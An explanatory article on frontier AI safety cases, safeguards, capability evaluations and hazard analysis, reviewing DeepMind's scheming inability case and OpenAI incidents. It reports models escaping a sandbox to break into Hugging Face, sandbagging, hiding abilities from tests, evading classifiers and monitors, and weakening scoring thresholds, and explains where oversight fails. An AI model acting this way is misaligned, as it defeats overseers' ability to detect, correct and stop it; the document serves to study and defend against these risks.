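# Safety cases and operational assurance for frontier AI: combining model evaluations with checks on safeguards

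## Background: capability thresholds, safeguards and safety cases

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards to those that have them. In a safety case, the developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operational assurance means continuing to check, while the system is in use, that its safeguards still work as described in the safety case. Safety cases come from older industries such as nuclear power, and AI developers began to adopt them in 2024. A few developers had already published safety frameworks, which are simpler.

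### How safety frameworks work

A safety framework is a company-wide policy for severe risks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and eleven other companies followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that all twelve frameworks include safeguards for release, eleven include protection against model theft, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight set conditions for halting development. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

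The usual design has two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The developer first runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, and compares the results with a capability threshold. This threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are necessary. A model that stays below it can be released without them. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

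OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level would significantly widen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI first applied the Critical level on 1 September 2026, to its model Astra. In *Path to Astra*, the company judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was already revising the framework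 by then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported OpenAI's view that the document no longer fits the systems the company is building.

Each company writes its own thresholds, in terms that leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's High level for biology means "meaningful" help that lets a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's High level, which METR sets out alongside OpenAI's, covers meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one. Neither definition quantifies "meaningful", and evaluations can miss abilities that a model has. OpenAI has since proposed that the industry share its thresholds and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence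 to preserve human control*. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the table of thresholds and safeguards but changes what a developer is expected to do when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions relied on AI Safety Levels, fixed standards of protection that rose with the model's abilities. The July 2026 version recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and lists measures that such an argument would probably need. Anthropic says it made this change because it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations or safeguards will be enough. It concedes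 that companies' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and that it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Still, the framework is now much closer to a safety case, because it centers on an argument about risk rather than a fixed set of measures.

### The main safeguards

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Frontier developers mostly rely on these:

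- Refusal training uses examples and feedback to teach the model to decline dangerous requests.
- Input and output classifiers are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that read a user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous.
- Monitors watch what a model does over the course of a task, including its tool use and its written reasoning, and raise alerts. Some of them read the model's internal activity instead of its text.
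- Sandboxing confines the model to a closed computing environment, with little or no access to the internet, to files or to outside tools.
- Access limits govern who may use the model and which of its abilities they get, through identity checks, tiers of permission and gradual release.
- Human review puts a flagged case in front of a member of staff. It is slow, but people may judge ambiguous cases better than software does.
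- Weight security protects the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitors or access limits.

All of these have known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training if a user can train the model further, and that rephrased requests ("jailbreaks") can get past it without any extra training. A user can evade some classifiers by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity generally need retraining for each new version of the model.

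Developers layer safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, and the mix depends on the stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training the company relies on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of how the model will behave. Once employees or customers use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, so more depends on the model's own behaviour and on the controls built around it. A list of safeguards is therefore of little use unless it specifies which model they apply to and where that model is used.

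### Risk, and how much of it may remain

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under bad conditions. For example, an AI agent with an internet connection it should not have is a hazard, even while the connection is unused. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Safeguards reduce risk but seldom eliminate it, and the remainder is called residual risk. Anthropic has committed to analysing this residual risk for each threat in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

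How much residual risk is acceptable? British safety law has an answer that is older than computing: the operator must reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which followed the death of a miner when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal put the risk on one side of the scale and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. An employer may leave a precaution out only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk that it would remove. As a rule of thumb, let $C$ be the cost of a safeguard, $\Delta R$ the expected harm it would prevent, valued in the same units, and $k$ a factor greater than one. The operator must install the safeguard unless

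$$C > k \cdot \Delta R.$$

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million a year and prevents £400,000 of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. With $k = 3$, the right-hand side is £1.2 million, which exceeds the cost, so the operator has to pay for the safeguard. Regulators expect a larger $k$ where the stakes are higher. They also set outer limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances, and seldom presses for further reductions once the risk is below one in a million.

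Constantin reports that OpenAI's newest monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model being monitored. Under the British rule, the company could leave it out only by showing that the expense was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. That requires an estimate of $\Delta R$, and nobody has a reliable one for a misbehaving AI agent. AI developers have so far used looser tests. OpenAI's standard is "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic explains in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, which means weighing the whole residual risk against the whole benefit. A very useful model could in principle pass that test while lacking a cheap and effective safeguard. The British rule would not allow this, because it applies to each additional safeguard.

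### What a safety case contains

The British Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which the UK government's AI institute, AISI, adopted as its starting point, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the word "defensible", which implies that someone is supposed to challenge the argument. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the argument has to be about outcomes. The statement "We ran the best available tests" describes a process and doesn't establish whether the system is safe.

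A safety case also goes further than a framework, because the developer must defend its thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to release in the way it has chosen. Showing that it kept to the thresholds is not enough, since it may have set them in the wrong place.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The case is meant to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They support this with an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it could not cause such harm even if it tried. The sketch includes a margin for a year's progress in prompting and surrounding software, plus some additional training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as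 an illustration, which is wise because it is hard to see how current evaluations could establish a probability that small.

An inability argument stops working once the model has the ability. The case must then rest on safeguards, or on evidence that the model will not use what it can do. Four terms are enough to follow such a case. A claim is a statement that the developer wants others to accept. The argument gives the reason why the smaller claims, taken together, establish the larger one. Evidence is what supports a claim at the bottom, such as a test result. A defeater is a reason or finding that would undermine a claim. Here is an invented example for a model that has crossed a biological threshold:

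- Claim: offering the model on the developer's website does not significantly help a novice to make a biological weapon.
  - Argument: the model has dangerous knowledge, but a novice can get at it neither through the website nor by theft.
    - Claim: the classifiers stop dangerous requests and answers.
      - Evidence: a skilled outside team tried for weeks to get round them and found no general method.
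      - Defeater: somebody publishes a method that works.
    - Claim: staff close the account of anyone who keeps trying.
      - Evidence: in drills, staff closed test accounts within an hour.
      - Defeater: at weekends the alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads.
    - Claim: outsiders cannot copy the weights.
      - Evidence: hired attackers failed to reach them.
      - Defeater: a new supplier has a connection that the attackers never tried.

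A defeater can disprove a claim or undermine the evidence for it. A published method for beating the classifiers shows that the first of the smaller claims is false. If the outside team turned out to be inexperienced, or to have had little to gain from success, the claim might still be true, but the evidence would no longer support it. More generally, AISI says that failed attacks count as evidence only alongside a positive argument that the attackers were capable and had good reason to try.

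### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

Safety cases developed in British nuclear regulation. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led Parliament to require licences for commercial nuclear sites, and through the 1960s operators had to satisfy a government inspectorate that each plant was safe. Other industries still relied mainly on fixed design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could obey every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. Some engineers argue that the method creates false assurance, since a sound case is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases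 work, although practitioners mostly believe that they do.

The first detailed proposals for frontier AI safety cases came in 2024. Clymer and colleagues grouped the possible arguments by their basis: the model's inability to cause a catastrophe, control measures strong enough to prevent one, the model's trustworthiness, or, for very advanced systems, the judgement of credible AI advisers. That year, AISI also began a programme of safety case sketches, and Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators might use completed safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then included versions of the idea in their frameworks.

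Developers were slow to put safety cases into practice. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's account of how it manages risk said that the company had introduced safety cases as a process. Researchers still dispute how faithfully safety cases for AI follow the older practice in other industries.

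### Ability, safeguards and noticing

Anyone making a safety case that relies on safeguards has to answer three questions, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Capability evaluations test what the model can do, which changes whenever the developer trains it further or gives it better tools.

A good test result from months ago is weak evidence that a safeguard works today. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards can lose their effect after release as attackers find new ways around them. Someone may also have changed a setting or swapped the model since the test.

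Whether an organisation would notice that a safeguard had stopped working depends at least as much on its alerts, staffing and habits as on its software. For example, a developer can have an excellent sandbox but no way of learning that a model has left it.

Two incidents at OpenAI show why a developer needs to assess both a model's abilities and its safeguards. In July 2026 an unreleased model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, as Constantin reports, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. As a result, nobody was in a position to notice that the sandbox had failed. In September a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. This time the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes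 and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alert at a point about half an hour after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The September result is more persuasive than the replay, because the people who built the new system already knew what had happened in July.

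## What a capability evaluation can and cannot support

The inability argument is that a model needs no special safeguards because it scores low on capability evaluations. A developer who uses this argument avoids the harder task of showing that a capable model will behave well, but the argument depends on much more than the scores.

### The four premises

An inability argument needs all of these to be true:

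1. The harm requires a certain ability.
2. The tests measure that ability.
3. The tests drew out everything the model can do.
4. The result stays valid for as long as the developer relies on it.

The cyberattack tests in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) show what each premise involves in practice. To decide which abilities matter, DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers. It chose four skills: researching a target, building tools, using them, and staying hidden. A premise like this fails if an attacker can cause the same harm with hardly any of the listed skills, for example by finding a working password in a public file.

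Capability evaluations measure an ability through proxy tasks, and the choice of tasks can determine the conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of DeepMind's 12 hard challenges, which cover single steps such as exploiting a known flaw. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack. DeepMind relied on the newer set to conclude that the model was below its threshold, which the older set alone could not have shown.

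Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. DeepMind gave the model command-line tools and web search, made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. That is a generous rule, which is what an inability argument needs. Elicitation can still fall short because of poor prompts, weak tools or too few attempts. It also fails if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse than it could. Even without sandbagging, a run of failures proves less than it seems to. If a model fails a task $n$ times in a row, the highest success rate $p$ still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is given by

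$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that fails a task in all 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 6%. A model with that rate can do the task, and a company that runs it on thousands of such tasks a day would often see it succeed.

A result goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools, and when outsiders discover better prompts. The argument needs all four premises to be true, so if each is 90% likely and they are independent, the argument has only about a 66% chance of being sound.

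### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, May 2025) includes an inability argument about scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The top claim is that a given model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument depends on the model's stealth, which is its ability to get round oversight, and its situational awareness, which is its ability to work out and use details of the setting it runs in.

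One branch of the case is about what harm requires. Phuong and colleagues reason that ordinary oversight of employees has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need the stealth of the best humans, as well as basic situational awareness. The other branch is about what the model lacks. It says that the model is missing at least one of the two. Writing $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for top human-level stealth and $A$ for basic situational awareness, the logic is

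$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H.$$

The logic is valid, so any weakness has to be in the premises.

DeepMind tested stealth with five tasks. In one, the model works as a customer support agent that can finish faster by breaking rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it. In others, the model must cover its tracks, slip banned content past a classifier, or steer a person towards a bad decision. Eleven further tasks test situational awareness. In a typical one, the model can produce only a limited amount of text but is given a job that needs more, so it can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing its own configuration.

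Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the most demanding stealth tasks and did not reliably find the hidden limits in the awareness tasks. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. Later models scored similarly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists three of eleven awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks as solved. DeepMind left out a fifth stealth task that earlier models could solve and assumed Deep Think could solve it too, so two of five is a fairer score. Gemini 3 Pro also solved three of eleven awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks in November 2025.

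It is unclear whether this safety case influenced any decision. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025), and the scheming paper came out more than a month later. DeepMind may have had the safety case internally before then.

### What outside reviewers found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the case as though it were meant to justify deployment. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with John Rushby, which requires enough confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers set out the case as claims, arguments and evidence, check the justification for each step, and search for defeaters, which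 are reasons to doubt the case. The developer must then answer every defeater or openly accept it as a residual risk. Reviewers may also build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow.

The reviewers found some problems before they looked at any evidence. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind also had not explained whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail.

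The reviewers then disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, citing two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

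CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument is about scheming. That reply would defend a narrower claim than the safety case's main claim, and it would not fully answer the objection. If one accepted change can do severe damage within an hour, a scheming model would need to deceive its overseers only once, and only briefly.

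#### The counter-case against the evaluations

The reviewers accept that the tests show something. They judge that the results give moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use. Their counter-case gives six reasons:

- DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging, so the scores are lower bounds on ability.
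- Nine of the eleven awareness tasks turn on noticing that a configuration file needs changing, which leaves about three distinct tests.
- Only two of the five stealth tasks provide meaningful support, and two others count weakly against the claim. In the decision task, models swayed people between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.
- Safety engineers usually want failure probabilities of around one in a billion where severe harm is possible, and nobody can establish that by testing a system from the outside. By the formula above, it would take about three billion representative trials without a failure.
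- A model that fails an awareness task may be unaware, or it may be aware and not act on what it knows.
- DeepMind offered no argument that behavioural tests, as a kind of evidence, are enough for a claim this serious.

Sandbagging is the most damaging of these, because a model that underperformed on purpose would undermine the results for both stealth and situational awareness. The safety case would then lose its apparent backup, which is that it still holds if the model has one of these abilities but lacks the other.

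The reviewers also criticize DeepMind for testing the model mainly by itself. They divide the deployed system into eleven components, only one of which is the language model. The others include memory, tool access, permissions, monitors and human reviewers. Stored notes can give a model information about its surroundings that it would otherwise have to infer, and a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to stealthy behavior. DeepMind's later tests gave the model some surrounding software, though much less than a working deployment would.

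#### The counter-case against human oversight

DeepMind's stealth requirement assumes that a company will supervise its AI systems at least as well as it supervises its staff. The reviewers found no description of who checks the model's work, how fast they can intervene, or who can shut the model down. They also doubt the comparison with employees. AI systems work faster, and many copies share the same weights and may make the same mistake. The systems can produce more than anyone has time to read, and people who have seen months of good work tend to check less carefully. A model may even help write the code used to monitor it.

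DeepMind had already raised ten of the twenty defeaters that the reviewers list in its own paper. It judged that the case would still hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft, but Barrett and colleagues report no response to the criticisms. They do not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they consider the gaps typical of the field. If DeepMind meant the paper only as research, some of the criticism is too harsh.

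### Why product testing is not enough

The third counter-case is that nobody can justify deploying a system capable of severe harm by testing the product alone. It is the most important for operational assurance because better tests would not answer it. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the processes and the organisation behind a product. The reviewers describe four ways a case built only on test scores can fail, and consider any one of them enough to defeat it.

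**Configuration management.** Developers update models continually, and a result for one version may not apply to the next. CrowdStrike's product had also passed earlier checks before the update that broke it. DeepMind ran its stealth and awareness tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and applied the results to the final version because general capability tests had shown no material change. That is reasonable, but it depends on the general tests being able to detect a change in stealth.

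Someone has to verify independently that evaluation software scores models correctly. AI models now write and review code at the companies that test them, and a model with access to the scoring program could loosen a threshold by a few percentage points. Months later, a stronger model would pass under the weakened standard. An ordinary bug could have the same effect.

**Organisational governance.** Test scores provide no assurance that a company will keep its oversight in place when a competitor releases a better model. DeepMind listed the economic incentive to weaken oversight among the defeaters (reasons the argument could fail), but its safety case contains no commitment to maintain oversight and gives nobody the authority to stop a release.

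An evaluation depends on the safety culture and competence of the people who choose the tests, set the pass marks and interpret the results. Phuong and colleagues describe some of their thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and advise readers to treat the human baselines cautiously. Such candour is welcome in a research paper, but the reviewers of a safety case would expect a competent internal process to deal with these weaknesses before anyone used the results.

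Some of these gaps may not be fatal. DeepMind has a safety council that makes release decisions, and evaluators outside the development team test its models. The safety case could have included these arrangements. The objection is that it left them out, so readers cannot judge whether they work. The reviewers also traced routes to harm that require neither stealth nor awareness, most of which begin with human error.

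### How long a result stays valid

Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to apply for four months to the immediate successors of the models they tested. Barrett and colleagues object that nothing measurable marks the end of that period. They add that DeepMind would spend those months improving its models' planning, creativity and understanding of others' beliefs, which make a model both more useful and better at scheming.

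A sensible limit depends on how fast abilities grow. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose that the horizon doubles every $D$ months and that a developer tests its models every $T$ months. Just before the next test, its newest model may exceed the last one tested by a factor of

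$$2^{T/D}.$$

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, that length grows by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8, between tests. If the tested model could manage two-hour tasks, its successor could manage tasks of more than five and a half hours before a new test replaced the old result.

| Doubling time | Lag with a test every four months | Lag with a test every six months |
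|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| 89 days | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) estimates 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time.

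The estimates have serious limits. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it could place Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, only at "at least 16 hours". The trend is therefore least certain for the most capable models, which matter most. The factor also applies to a developer that keeps upgrading its models while relying on an old evaluation result. A model whose weights stay the same improves only through better tools and prompts, and usually more slowly.

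Dangerous abilities also do not all grow at the same rate as the time horizon. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of twelve hard cyber challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, while the stealth and awareness scores barely changed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that DeepMind reported gains on its misalignment tests for the next version but gave no details.

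Developers allow for growth by setting an alert threshold below the level that worries them. DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the last measured time horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.8, an alert based on it would have to trigger at about 35% of the dangerous level. DeepMind may test more often or move its thresholds if models improve too quickly for the margin.

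### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

Until the spring of 2025, leading developers said that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Within a few months four of them had changed their position on biological weapons. A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, identifies the models:

- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.
- OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent, in July, and GPT-5, in August.
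- Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in August.
- xAI: Grok 4, which the company released in July and declared potentially dangerous in August.

These companies said that their models might help an extremist build a weapon and that their safeguards would prevent it, but none had shown that its model could provide such help. Google DeepMind released Deep Think on 1 August after finding that it had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company had not yet determined whether the model had reached the critical level, and it relied on extra safeguards and an internal safety case. DeepMind later made it a general rule to treat a model as having reached a critical level if it cannot rule that out.

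Weak evidence of danger tends to favour release in an inability argument, but under a "cannot rule out" rule it triggers safeguards, which the developer must then show to work. According to the AI Lab Watch post, Anthropic and OpenAI published decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, while DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. The post also expressed scepticism about every company's protection against theft of the weights.

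In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had placed Deep Think below the critical level after all. It also found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level, which made it acceptable for deployment, and that it was below even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology benchmarks. Between the two models' evaluations, DeepMind had rewritten the threshold to focus on expected real-world harm. The new definition may well be better, but a model can fall below a threshold because the developer has changed how the threshold is defined.

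In cybersecurity, developers continued to move towards safeguards in 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February, according to its system card. Reuters reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and OpenAI applied that level on 1 September. Once a developer accepts that a model may be dangerous, capability evaluations mainly show which safeguards it needs and how strong they must be. Overestimating the model's capabilities then adds expense and inconvenience, while underestimating them leaves safeguards switched off, as happened at OpenAI in July.

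### When the danger does not show in the score

Many developers still use capability thresholds to decide which risks to accept. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company deems a model's risk acceptable if an assessment finds that the model has reached none of the listed levels. It requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level. Below that level, the company therefore relies only on the inability argument and does not have to set it out in a safety case.

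A capability score is also an incomplete measure of risk, because it doesn't directly measure how likely or how severe harm would be. The car industry's risk classification, which Barrett and colleagues apply to DeepMind's case, considers how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and whether anyone could control it. A model poses different risks in a closed laboratory than in the software that updates Android phones, even though its score is the same.

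The problem is worse for a danger that can hide. A low score is good evidence of inability only if a capable model would probably have scored higher. Bayes' rule expresses this as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{unable})}{P(\text{low score} \mid \text{able})}.$$

In an invented example, a model that lacks the tested capability scores low 95% of the time. In a well-run test of cyber skills, a capable model might score low only 10% of the time, so a low score is 9.5 times as likely from a model that lacks the skills. If the test is instead for scheming, and a capable schemer would hide its ability 90% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.06 and a low score is almost no evidence that the model can't scheme. A stealthier model could even score lower while posing more risk. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such tests are useful only for a limited time, and that DeepMind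 had no means of noticing when that time had ended.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its misalignment levels exploratory and did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Evaluation scores still influenced the company's judgement. When outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

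The April 2026 framework sets a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level must undergo regular assessments of the remaining risk, which may consider the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. The acceptance rule does not require these assessments below that level, so a model that kept its scores low by concealing its abilities might never undergo them.

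## Hazards that model tests miss

A model can pass every test and still contribute to a serious accident, because harm may come from how the people, software and rules around it interact. Hazard analysis is the search for dangerous states before they lead to harm. An analysis of the whole system covers the model, the staff who supervise it, the programs that restrict it and the policies behind those restrictions.

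Some accidents happen even though no part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs was known to make the sensors give false signals, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and the software both behaved as specified, so testing either one against its specification would not have found the problem.

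Tests of a model by itself can miss hazards. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for such hazards at a company where an AI agent writes code. They used three safety engineering methods (STPA, STECA and FRAM) to examine what could still go wrong with the usual safeguards in place.

### A coding agent in a generic laboratory

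Carlucci and colleagues study a composite company, which they built from current law and from what frontier developers, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, have published about their safeguards. Its staff give tasks to a coding agent, an AI system that writes code, runs commands and sometimes works alone for a whole day. The agent can change the company's shared program code and read the code of some of its own safeguards.

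Those safeguards are substantial. An AI monitor reads most of the agent's sessions, including its written reasoning. A second program filters out most alerts, and people examine a few dozen cases a week. Staff review code before it enters the codebase and must approve any command not on a permitted list. At least some agents run in sandboxes. Because the composite company combines well-documented measures from several companies, it may be better protected than any real one.

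The study defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition covers much more than an AI that escapes or seizes power, and loss of control can develop over months without any dramatic event.

### STPA: a shutdown that comes too late

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the late 2000s. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands, and feedback is the information it gets back. Every controller acts on a picture of the thing it controls, and if that picture is wrong or out of date, the controller may give a harmful command or fail to give a necessary one.

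In the first of the analysis's four steps, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Carlucci and colleagues list six losses and concentrate on two, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. They also list eight hazards. H-4 is the most relevant to capability evaluations because it covers safeguards that do not match the deployed model's actual abilities or autonomy.

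Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. H-4 becomes SC-4a, which requires the safeguards to match or exceed the model's abilities and autonomy at all times. If they do not, SC-4b requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what the existing ones can handle.

Satisfying SC-4b is harder than it looks because the company has to compare the model's abilities with what its safeguards can handle whenever either changes. The escape of OpenAI's unmonitored model in July 2026 is a clear example of H-4.

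The next step is to draw the control structure, which in this study has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The safety team can shut down the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can also shut down the agent, send it instructions and change its permissions. The agent acts on the codebase.

Analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. For example, the safety team might shut down the agent only after it has produced harmful output, an unsafe control action labeled UCA-4.3a in the study.

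The last step is to explain how that could happen. In one loss scenario, staff recognise the danger but the approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches them. Both can happen without anything breaking. Some other scenarios are more technical, such as when staff withdraw a permission while the agent still holds a stored credential, or shut down an agent that has already started other processes. The team used a language model to help generate about 250 detailed scenarios, then used another instance of the model to group them into the 35 types in the paper.

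### Fast enough oversight and separate tests

Another of the eight hazards, H-6, is that the agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. The corresponding constraint, SC-6a, requires oversight to be fast enough for every action that matters to safety. Let $t_d$ be the time needed to detect a dangerous action, $t_r$ the time needed to respond, and $t_h$ the time before serious harm becomes unavoidable. The requirement is then

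$$t_d + t_r < t_h.$$

In the composite company, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent finishes its session. If the agent does something dangerous in the first minute of an eight-hour session, a person sees the warning almost eight and a half hours later, when the code may already be in use. The example is slightly unfair because it combines OpenAI's review time with Anthropic's evidence of day-long sessions. The most autonomous agents also run in sandboxes or under classifiers that can block an action immediately, but the composite company has not evaluated those controls against its own list of risks.

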